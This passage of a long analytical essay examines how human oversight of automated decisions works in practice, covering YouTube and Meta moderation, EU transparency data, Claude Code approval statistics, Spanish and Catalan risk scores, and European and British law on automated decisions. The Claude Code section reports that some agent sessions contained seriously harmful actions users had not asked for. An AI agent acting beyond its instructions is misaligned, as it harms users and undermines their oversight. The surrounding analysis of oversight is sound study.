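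Lawfare called the change a natural experiment, but it was a messy one because YouTube lowered its standard for removing videos at the same time as it lost reviewers. YouTube could have limited removals to what its remaining staff could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. It chose instead to remove more videos, knowingly accepting lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

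Suppose a classifier scores each video from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to break the rules. With a cut-off of 95, it removes 1,000 videos, 20 of them wrongly. With a cut-off of 80, it removes 2,000, 300 of them wrongly. The share of removals that are wrong rises from 2% to 15%, although the software is the same. YouTube's results from its bad quarter therefore don't show how accurate its software would have been under the old standard.

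### The reviewers come back

In September 2020, about six months after sending its reviewers home, YouTube began bringing more of them back. Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) reports that YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times about the plan. The newspaper described the machines as "overzealous censors", as quoted in the blog post *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020). YouTube had wanted more automation for years, but after trying it and seeing the mistakes, it reversed part of the change.

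YouTube had said in August that it was sending returning reviewers to "the highest impact areas", so they did not necessarily go back to their old work. A reviewer who used to check ordinary flags might now see only the difficult ones, while software decided the rest.

In the later quarter in the table, 13% of appeals succeeded, which is lower than during the emergency and lower than the 22% that Tubefilter (2020) gives for the last quarter of 2019. YouTube may have been making fewer mistakes, or more people may have been filing hopeless appeals. Google has also changed some of its definitions, so small differences between distant quarters mean little.

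The share of removed YouTube videos that software flagged first did not return to its old level. It was 95% in the emergency quarter, according to Screen Rant, and 96.5% in a quarter that Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* displayed in early 2025. But flagging was already mostly automatic in 2019, and these percentages do not show whether a person or software decided to remove the videos.

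Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers the first half of 2025, when software detected 42.4 million of the violations that YouTube acted on in the European Union and people detected 0.5 million. After software detects a video, moderators "may review" it. In some cases the software acts by itself, and it can apply a strike to a channel. In 2020, YouTube presented an automatic strike as an exception that required very high confidence. Five years later, Google listed it among the ordinary uses of automation without that caution, though the underlying practice may be the same.

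The same report does include one count of decisions that nobody reviewed. YouTube received about 742,000 legal notices asking it to remove material, and processed 222,000 of them, or 30%, with no human involvement. Most notices that Google handles this way are copyright claims from senders with a good record, and these claims are among the easiest cases.

YouTube had the equivalent of just over 8,600 full-time moderators worldwide in June 2025, including contractors. The Financial Times put the team at 10,000 in 2020. The two counts may not cover the same jobs, but they suggest a modest fall at most, so YouTube clearly did not replace its reviewers wholesale.

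### What the EU's database records

Since September 2023 the European Commission has kept a public database of moderation decisions. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to explain each removal or restriction to the user and send a copy to the database. Each entry records whether software detected the material and whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or made by a person. In principle, these entries provide the information missing from the 2020 figures.

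In September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion decisions from 367 platforms over the previous six months and counted 43% of them as fully automated. Many of these decisions probably did not involve speech, so the 43% may describe shop listings better than posts. The eight largest social media platforms submitted only 630 million entries in the second half of 2025, about a sixth of the later total. Google Shopping alone took 2.6 billion actions in the first half of 2025, mostly before anyone could see the listing.

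The platforms' own labels are also unreliable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the database with the same companies' own transparency reports. The table shows how four platforms labelled their decisions in the second half of 2025 and how well they said their automated systems performed. Precision is the share of a system's removals that were correct, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts it caught.

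| Platform | Labels in the database | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | None fully automated | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | None fully automated | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | Mostly fully automated | 98% | 94% |
| X (formerly Twitter) | Nearly all manual | 99.8% | 99% |

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes extensive automated moderation in its reports, yet it labelled no decisions as fully automated. X labelled nearly all its decisions manual, although it made them almost instantly. TikTok counted 259 million decisions of one common type in its report but entered 169 million in the database.

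These problems date back to at least 2023. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found no fully automated decisions in Meta's entries, and *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that X reported no automation while TikTok fully automated most or all of its decisions. The labels had hardly changed by late 2025, although at least one company, Meta, had changed its methods. A chart of the automated share over time would therefore mainly show how companies label their decisions.

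YouTube's figures are the strangest. It reported a recall of 0.15% for user content, meaning its systems caught 15 of every 10,000 violations, even though software is the first to flag nearly everything YouTube removes. YouTube may have counted only what the systems removed without human review. That would mean people still make almost all of its removal decisions, but YouTube doesn't explain the figure well enough to support that conclusion.

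### How often they get it wrong

A company's reported error rate depends heavily on what it divides by. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. People post hundreds of billions of items each quarter. If they posted 200 billion, Meta could wrongly remove almost 200 million and still be under 0.1%. Facebook's precision of 96% in Europe means that 4 in every 100 automated removals there are mistakes. Both figures can be true, but the first sounds much more reassuring because it divides by all posts instead of by automated removals.

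Appeals give higher rates because people challenge the decisions they think are wrong. In the EU, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Outside bodies that settle disputes overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the content between April 2025 and March 2026. These reversals show that many users can now get a person to look at their case, although only after the platform has acted. They can't show that machines make worse decisions than people, because people made some of the decisions that were reversed.

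Error rates also differ by language. Google tested the automated decisions on Google Maps in the first half of 2025 and found them 94% accurate in Greek but 72% accurate in Maltese, a language for which it listed no Maps moderators.

### Meta and TikTok change course

In January 2025 Meta cut back some of its automated enforcement, saying that it had been removing too much harmless material. It said its systems would keep searching for serious violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, but would wait for users to report less serious ones. The change reduced the number of decisions made by automated systems without passing them to human reviewers, since nobody now judges a mildly offensive post unless a user reports it.

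NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta also planned to let AI handle up to 90% of its internal risk reviews, in which staff had checked whether a new feature might harm users before it launched. That August, TikTok told hundreds of moderation and safety staff in Britain that their jobs were at risk as it moved work to other offices and relied more on AI. TikTok had already been labelling most of its EU moderation decisions as fully automated since at least early 2024.

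In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside moderation companies and more on systems built on large language models, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, Meta said it would deploy the new systems once they "consistently perform better than our current methods". It wanted them to take over repetitive reviews of graphic material, as well as areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing tactics.

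By June 2026, Meta had reportedly replaced about half of its human moderation on Facebook and Instagram and was aiming for more than 90% automation by late that year. The source, OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), is an AI-generated summary, so it is weaker evidence than Meta's own announcement. If it is roughly right, Meta shifted more moderation to automation in a few months of 2026 than YouTube seems to have kept of the automation it added during the pandemic.

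Meta's condition is what justified learning would require, as long as somebody can check whether it is met. But Meta is also starting to use AI to estimate how much rule-breaking material remains on its platforms, and these estimates depend on who labels the samples. The estimated share of nudity on Instagram rose in late 2025 partly because Meta had changed how it trained its reviewers. If AI both removes posts and labels the samples, the two systems could miss the same violations, and moderation could appear to improve when it hasn't.

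### Was it a ratchet?

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of emergency powers that outlast the emergency. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that the American government expanded in wars and depressions and then shrank, but stayed larger than it would have been without the crisis, partly because people had grown used to its new role.

Estimating what would have happened without the pandemic is the difficult part. If software alone decided 20% of a platform's removals in 2019, and this share was already growing by five percentage points a year, it would have reached 50% by 2025 without the pandemic. An actual share of 50% in 2025 would therefore show no ratchet, even though it is far higher than in 2019. If the share were 65%, the earlier trend would leave 15 percentage points unexplained.

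YouTube's retreat fits the middle stage of Higgs's account, in which an emergency power shrinks. There is little evidence for the last stage, in which the power remains greater than it was before the crisis. Reviewers came back, and successful appeals became rarer than before the pandemic. Automatic flagging stayed high, but it was already at 87% before the pandemic and had little room to grow. For comments, it was above 99% a year before reviewers went home, so the pandemic can't have caused that high rate.

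The volume of material explains much of the automation. YouTube removed 1.25 billion comments in one recent quarter. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would take about 3.5 million hours, the full-time work of more than 7,000 people for that quarter, and this excludes videos and the comments that stayed up. YouTube also removed 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025, according to Google's *Transparency Center*. This is over 10 million a quarter, not far below the emergency record.

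The changes of 2026 have a more immediate cause than the pandemic. Today's language models were not available to Meta in 2020, and the company would save money by replacing outside firms if software can do their work. Political pressure has favored more automated moderation at some times and less at others. Lawfare noted that platforms used to offer AI to lawmakers as a solution to harmful content, and that in the spring of 2020 the public mostly wanted more removals. By January 2025, Meta was responding to complaints about censorship, and it switched off some of its automation.

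The emergency may still have made later steps easier. The companies learned that their platforms could run for months with few reviewers, and they built the systems and appeal procedures this required. This is the kind of falling cost that Volokh describes. YouTube's treatment of strikes is the most likely example of a change that was never fully reversed. But the evidence so far suggests that the pandemic temporarily sped up a shift that was already under way.

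A proper test would need the quarterly share of removals since 2019 that took effect before any person had seen the post. YouTube must have recorded this for individual videos in 2020, because withholding the strikes required knowing which ones no reviewer had checked.

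## Usage records from AI agents and public agencies

Anthropic can count how often people approve, refuse or interrupt the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, and it published three sets of results in 2026. Comparable figures are missing for YouTube. There is much less data on how often staff in the Spanish police and Catalan prisons depart from a risk score. Both kinds of record describe real work, unlike most experiments on supervision.

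### Approving less and interrupting more

A Claude Code user types an instruction, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, stops to ask something, or is interrupted. This is called a turn. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a period when the program asked for approval of each action by default, but users could choose to approve all actions automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

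Anthropic thinks the two figures together show a change in the method of oversight, though the first alone looks like a loss of it. Someone who approves every action beforehand has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users changed from gates to switches. The Decoder, a news site, was less impressed and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their interruption rate was nearly double, but still only 9 turns in 100.

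A permission request waits until the user answers it, but an interruption happens only if the user is watching. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in 32% of the time to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, 17% of the time because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% of the time because they already had enough help to carry on alone.

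It isn't even clear that experienced users intervene more often overall, because the comparison depends on how many permission requests a typical turn contains. Anthropic later reported that users refuse 3% of these requests. If a turn contained five requests and each had an independent 3% chance of refusal, a user who answered them all would refuse at least one in 14% of turns, more than the 9% of turns that experienced users interrupt. With two requests per turn, the figure would be only 6%.

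The people with 750 sessions are unusual, too. The approval figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. These users may have trusted the agent from the start, while more doubtful users may have given up after a few weeks. Some of the increase would then reflect who stayed rather than a change in anyone's habits. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions, and that some people were simply changing a default they had never wanted.

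In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January, one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes. The increase did not jump when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that people were gradually allowing the agent to do things it could already do. But the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

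The best evidence that people learn to intervene less because an agent has improved comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude itself rated whether tasks had succeeded, and employees of the company that makes the agent may not be typical users.

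When outside customers built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in the most complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, so people oversee a smaller share of the work in the tasks that are hardest to follow.

### Who plans and who carries out the plan

Counting approvals gives the same weight to deleting a file as to building a new product. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) distinguishes planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change. A classifier processed the transcripts of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, listed the meaningful decisions in each, and attributed every one to the user or to Claude. Users made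 about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

Suppose a session involves 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions. At these rates, the user makes 7 planning decisions and 8 execution decisions, or 30% of the total. Whether the user is still in charge depends on how much those 7 planning decisions settle. Deciding to use customers' real data during planning might matter more than all 40 execution decisions, but running the wrong command during execution could also destroy that data.

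People who knew more about a task delegated more of it. Each instruction from a user the classifier rated an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and expert sessions succeeded more often. This counts against the idea that people delegate mainly because they have lost the skill to do the work themselves. The data don't show whether the division of labor is shifting, because the 70% is an average over seven months, and a steady fall from 80% to 60% would produce the same average.

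### A new default

By the summer of 2026, many users had stopped answering permission requests one at a time. Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. As of June, about half of the people using the command-line version had given the agent standing permission for some kinds of commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Users who saw requests approved 97% of them.

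Users treated plans very differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented before starting work. A rate that high shows they were not approving plans by reflex. It doesn't measure how many errors they caught, since users may reject a plan with no mistakes because they want something else.

On 14 August, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. The check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones, and users can still choose to approve actions themselves. On 22 October, the company announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps the following week, again for new sessions on several plans.

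Anthropic mainly argued that the automated check is safer than permission requests as people actually use them. It cited the experiment in which paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the check did. It also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those that relied on manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the new default, which lets the agent work longer without stopping. Business customers who adopted it produced about 25% more proposed code changes.

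The company changed the default openly in August and published its reasons. The earlier change in how people used the program looks much more like creeping normalization. Each user who told the program to stop asking about one kind of command took a small step, and nobody had to argue that people should give up approving actions. The official default was still to ask for a person's approval, but much of the practice had already moved away from that, and the company changed the rule to match.

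Anthropic set out to test whether the check was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". This compares the check with a practice that had already weakened. The original standard was a user who reads each request, and such a user might do much better than average.

But few users may ever have reviewed every request as carefully as the product's design assumed. The paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. For someone who had turned the requests off altogether, switching to the automated check would add supervision. Judging by the rejected plans, another possible response is to ask people fewer questions and save their attention for the ones they have opinions about.

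Anthropic had made part of the argument in February, when it advised governments against requiring people to approve every action an AI agent takes, saying such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". This is a reasonable reading of its data, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the advice, because its product sells better with less friction.

The new default will make later usage figures harder to interpret. Before August, users had to do something to delegate more, but new users on the affected plans now delegate by leaving the settings alone. A rise in automatic approval after that date will therefore be weak evidence of greater trust.

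### Risk scores in Spanish police stations and prisons

Spain's police have used a program called VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer asks her questions and enters the answers, and the resulting risk level helps determine what protection she gets, such as regular patrols past her home. Officers may overrule the program, but The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that they accepted its risk level about 95% of the time.

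Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit, gives the same 95% figure and cites a 2014 study. A single old figure can't show whether officers overruled the program more often in 2007 than they do today, or whether their judgment wore away.

The rules also discourage overrides. According to Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, officers may raise a score but not lower it, and must write an additional report explaining why they disagree with it. As in lending, the person who departs from the score has to justify doing so. An overworked officer who would have raised a borderline score may leave it unchanged to avoid the extra paperwork.

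The rule against lowering scores has either not always existed or not always worked. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the program rated a woman's risk as low and Civil Guard officers, without further inquiries, reduced it to the lowest level. In September 2020 a Spanish court ruled against the Interior Ministry for failing to protect her properly. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports a 2022 case in which officers in Madrid accepted a low score for Lobna Hemid and sent her home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later.

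According to ministry figures in Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024), about 8% of the women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. These cases suggest that a good officer could have improved on the program's ratings more than 5% of the time. They don't prove that an officer should have raised these women's scores, because harm is still possible when the risk is low.

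High acceptance of VioGén's ratings may still be partly justified. Martínez Garay (*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, 2025) found that VioGén is good at identifying women at low risk, most of whom suffer no later attack, but weaker at identifying those at high risk. About 85% of the women in active cases were in the lower categories, where agreeing with the program is usually right. Many women with high scores also suffer no further attack, probably in part because of police protection.

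When the government overhauled VioGén in January 2025, it removed the "no risk" rating and required officers to enter more information. These changes improve the score but don't give officers a larger part in the decision. American bank regulators took a similar approach when old scorecards failed, recommending better ones. Natalia Morlas, who leads a victims' rights group, welcomed the overhaul but said that a victim "has to be treated by people, not by machines".

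Prisons in Catalonia have used a similar tool, RisCanvi, since 2009. It estimates, among other things, the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and staff consider its results when deciding on temporary leave and parole. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, the official Jordi Camps says that the staff who validate the results agree with the program "in 95% of cases, if not more". Some of this agreement arises because psychologists and social workers interview the prisoner and enter their own assessments, so the program's results already reflect professional judgment.

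A 2014 official report allows a rough test of whether RisCanvi deserved 95% agreement. RisCanvi rated 77% of those who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not reoffend as low risk. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of RisCanvi's predictions of reoffending were wrong. These figures imply that about 11% of prisoners reoffended. For 1,000 prisoners, the results would be roughly as follows.

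| RisCanvi's rating | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Share of ratings that proved right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high risk | 85 | 383 | 18% |
| Low risk | 25 | 507 | 95% |

Staff would rarely have been wrong to agree with nearly every low rating, but they would usually have been wrong to treat every medium or high rating as a prediction of reoffending. They agreed with 95% of ratings overall, so they could have disagreed with relatively few of the higher ones. A "medium" rating can still be reasonable for someone who never reoffends.

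The developers have since changed RisCanvi, partly to reduce false alarms. Singh and Castillo (2026) report in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that external auditors now criticize it for missing too many people who reoffend. If staff were checking its ratings against experience, they should have started to doubt the low ratings more and the high ones less, but one official's estimate of overall agreement can't show whether they did.

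Euronews (2024) reports that RisCanvi was originally meant for certain prisoners, such as murderers and sex offenders, but was later extended to the general prison population. Assessing everyone on all 43 factors would have been expensive, so its developers added a ten-item version. When a tool spreads from a few hundred serious cases to thousands of ordinary ones, it affects many more decisions, even if staff agree with it as often as before.

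Other people may rely on a score even when prison staff have treated it with caution. Martínez Garay found that when courts review prison decisions, prosecutors tend to give medium and high ratings great weight without allowing for how often those ratings are wrong. An override rate measured inside the prison would not include this influence.

People who work with these tools may still hold the human-authority norm. Professionals interviewed for *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) did not foresee using a fully automated system to assess criminal risk, though they valued an algorithm's help with training, consistency and difficult cases. If Catalan staff feel the same way, they believe a person should decide, yet they almost always reach the same answer as the program. They could have good reason to agree with it, or the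 norm could be eroding, with practice having changed and beliefs not yet.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Suppose a coding agent makes 10,000 permission requests, of which 10 are dangerous. Four users could respond as follows.

| User | Requests refused | Dangerous requests caught | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only the dangerous requests | 10 | 10 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
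| Refuses all the dangerous requests and 290 others | 300 | 10 | 97% |
| Refuses 300 harmless requests | 300 | 0 | 97% |

The approval rates of the perfect reviewer and the one who never reads anything differ by only 0.1 percentage points. The last two reviewers have the same approval rate that Anthropic reported, although one catches every dangerous request and the other catches none. When dangerous requests are this rare, the approval rate mostly reflects how people respond to harmless ones.

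Override rates are more informative where mistakes are common and someone can compare the override rate with the mistake rate. For a risk score, this comparison requires telling mistakes from bad luck, which is difficult when the score predicts only a chance of violence.

### Measuring the review itself

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organizations measure the quality of oversight. Several of their proposals would help tell the users in the table apart, or at least show when one of them had stopped paying attention.

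- Review time against difficulty. Reviewers should take longer over complicated requests, and a fall in review time while the approval rate stays the same is a warning sign.
- Disagreement against workload. A reviewer who rejects fewer answers late in a shift, or as the cases get harder, may have stopped judging them.
- Requests for more information. Reviewers should ask more questions when more is at stake, and one who has stopped asking may have stopped reviewing.
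- Planted errors. An organization inserts mistakes that it already knows about and counts how many the reviewer catches.
- Later audits. A second reviewer re-examines past decisions.

Planted errors come closest to measuring how well reviewers catch mistakes, but the test needs many of them. If a reviewer catches 25 out of 50, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 64%, so a moderate decline over six months would be hard to detect. Planting errors also makes errors more common, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that people who get feedback find a larger share of targets when targets are more common. The test could therefore overstate how well reviewers do on an ordinary day.

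Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff performance. People also adapt to whatever an employer measures. For example, a police officer who knows the system records review time can leave a case open on screen while doing something else.

Audits avoid some of these problems and would suit VioGén. The police could sample old cases in which officers accepted a low score, and give the files to experienced officers who don't know the score or what happened next. If these reviewers rated many of the women at higher risk, and those women had suffered more attacks than the others, the original officers had deferred to the program when the file gave them reason not to. If the reviewers mostly agreed with the low scores, or if the women they rated higher had been attacked no more than chance would predict,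 the 95% acceptance rate would look like good judgment.

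## Laws that require a human decision, read over fifty years

Spanish police officers accept VioGén's rating 95% of the time, but legally they still make the decision. European data-protection law mainly restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, so an officer's signature can change which rights a person has.

Legislators have written laws requiring a human decision since 1978. A statute has a date and an author, so it can show when a country openly changed its position on this requirement, though it shows much less about what the person who signs the decision does.

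### From a ban to a permission

France's data law of January 1978 barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour on an automated profile of that person's personality. It barred officials and private companies only from making such a profile the "sole" basis of a decision, so a bank or a ministry could use one as long as the decision also had another basis.

The idea of a sole basis carried over into European law. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing" that evaluated personal aspects such as their creditworthiness or conduct. It made exceptions for some contracts and for decisions authorised by law.

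Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, kept the key phrase. Fieldfisher's *Automated individual decision making, including profiling* reproduces the article, which applies to any solely automated decision with legal or "similarly" significant effects, whether or not the processing evaluates someone's personal qualities. This is broader than the directive, but the article also added an exception for people who give explicit consent. A company that relies on consent or a contract must let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

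The EU's rule depends on whether a person took part in the decision, but the rule Germany adopted for its public authorities in 2017 depends on whether the decision requires judgment. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine if another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgment. A fee set by a fixed table could qualify, but not a permit that depends on whether the neighbours would suffer unreasonable noise.

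| Law | How it treats significant decisions made by a machine alone |
|---|---|
| France, 1978, courts | Forbids them, and forbids judges to rely on a personality profile at all |
| France, 1978, officials and companies | Forbids them if a personality profile is the sole basis |
| EU directive, 1995 | Gives people a right not to be subject to them, with exceptions |
| GDPR, adopted 2016 | Forbids them, with exceptions that carry safeguards |
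| Germany, 2017, public authorities | Permits them if a specific law allows it and no judgment is needed |
| United Kingdom, since February 2026 | Permits them with safeguards, but forbids most that use sensitive data |

Lawyers long disagreed about whether the European texts contained a ban or only a right that people had to claim. If a lender uses a program to refuse 10,000 people and 50 of them object, a ban makes all 10,000 refusals unlawful unless an exception applies, while a right that people must claim affects only the 50. The EU's Court of Justice settled the question for the GDPR in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which read Article 22 as a ban.

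In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposed text is phrased as a permission, under which a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing", but only in the same three cases of contract, legal authorisation and consent.

One addition changes more than the tone, because it would let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Under a strict reading of the 2016 text, a bank with capable loan officers would struggle to argue that it needed to automate its lending. Under the proposal, having those officers would no longer count against the bank. The Commission needs the European Parliament and the member states to agree to the change.

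### Britain reverses the starting point

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's Article 22 when it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the reform as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

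An organisation may now let a machine make most significant decisions about people without first showing that they consented, that a contract requires it or that a law authorises it. But it must tell them about such decisions, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and give them access to human intervention.

These safeguards mostly apply after the machine has decided. In Baum and Laux's terms, they replace a gate with a switch, and the person affected usually has to ask for the review. Suppose a lender's program refuses 10,000 applicants, and a careful officer who read every file would have approved 1,000 of them. If 5% of the refused applicants ask for a review and the officer approves 30% of those, 150 people get their loans. The other 850 remain refused and never learn that the officer would have approved them.

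Stricter rules remain for sensitive information, such as a person's health, ethnicity or religion. An automated system may use it to make a significant decision without human involvement only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or law requires the decision and there is a substantial public interest.

The same Act sets different standards for the police and the intelligence services. The police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then be meaningfully involved in reconsidering the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as "entirely automated" only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision therefore avoids that label if an intelligence officer could have stepped in, even if that officer has never done so.

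The government did this openly. While the bill was before Parliament, Computer Weekly warned in *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* that it "materially relaxed" the restrictions. Computer Weekly also reports that in November 2025 Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the government's approach and the Act had "decimated" people's protections. The start date attracted less attention. The law firm Travers Smith wrote in *UK's data protection reforms take effect* that the main reforms came into force "with minimal notice".

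The sharpest official criticism came from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members sit in both Houses. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026) followed an inquiry with more than 70 written submissions and ten oral evidence sessions. It found the law on AI "patchy and confused", and noted that people often don't know a system has affected them. This weakens the new British safeguards in particular, because people can't contest a machine's decision if they don't know a machine made it.

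The committee wants a dedicated AI law, a new regulator, and advance approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Organisations would also have to disclose when they use AI that significantly affects people and explain what they use it for, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government made no commitments in the two months it had to respond. The campaign group had given evidence to the inquiry and supports a new law.

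### What makes human involvement meaningful

The British Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The phrase does not appear in the GDPR, but explanations of Article 22 commonly use it, including Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). The phrase is meant to stop an organisation from escaping the rules by having an employee sign whatever the machine produces.

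The Act doesn't say how much a reviewer has to do, only that anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The joint committee, quoted in *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), wrote that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough, and that the reviewer should know enough and be independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

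A loan officer might receive 240 recommended refusals in an eight-hour day, which leaves two minutes for each. If the officer sees only a score and needs a manager's approval to disagree, the officer lacks the information, time and power that meaningful involvement requires, even though an employee's name is on every refusal. The law would probably still treat these as automated decisions, but an applicant who receives a letter with the officer's name on it has no easy way to find out that the decision was automated.

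The researcher Ben Wagner called this arrangement quasi-automation in 2019. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) pairs Wagner's term with "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's name for a person who takes the blame when a highly automated system fails. Together the two ideas explain how a signature can satisfy a rule yet defeat its purpose. The organisation can point to a human decision, and the officer is held responsible for a judgment they never had a real chance to make.

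Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the safeguards in Article 22C stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved, even if the AI strongly influenced the result. If an officer conscientiously skims a file for ten minutes, with a low score at the top of the page, and refuses the application, the applicant has no right under Article 22C to another human review. Experiments on automation bias suggest that the score may still have determined the outcome.

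Huq looks for a remedy in an older case about schools. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, decided to keep its grammar schools instead of replacing them with comprehensive ones. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time and ordered it to replace the schools. The House of Lords found that the education secretary had not established whether the council could manage without the teachers. The case established that public authorities must take reasonable steps to get the information they need for a decision.

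Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should find out whether the system is suitable and reliable. For instance, an official who stops someone's housing benefit because of a fraud score would need to know whether anyone had tested the program on similar claims. This requirement would give the claimant a legal argument even where a human had made the decision.

Courts uphold such claims, however, only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig has suggested a more demanding review where AI contributes significantly to a decision, but Huq thinks the existing test is adequate. Courts do not have to accept either proposal. The duty also would not help someone refused a loan by a private bank.

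Ben Green raised a deeper objection to relying on reviewers in 2022. After examining 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, Green argued that many depend on abilities people do not reliably have, and warned that such policies can give false reassurance about a flawed system. If Green is right, a stricter definition of "meaningful" may improve the records of human review without improving the review itself.

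The EU's AI Act tries to answer this objection for high-risk systems. Crick summarises Article 14 as covering awareness of automation bias and, where appropriate, the ability to disregard, override or stop the system. In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that "nobody says how exactly" companies should do this, although most global companies will have to comply by December 2027. Telling people about automation bias did not prevent it in the studies Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, so awareness alone is a weak safeguard.

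A person who corrects few errors can still serve a purpose. Rebecca Crootof and colleagues note that people may be there to correct mistakes, to justify a decision, to answer for it, or to slow it down. An officer who never overturns a score can still explain a refusal to the applicant. A law that requires "a human" without saying what the person is there to do will be hard to enforce and easy to satisfy.

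### When the score is already the decision

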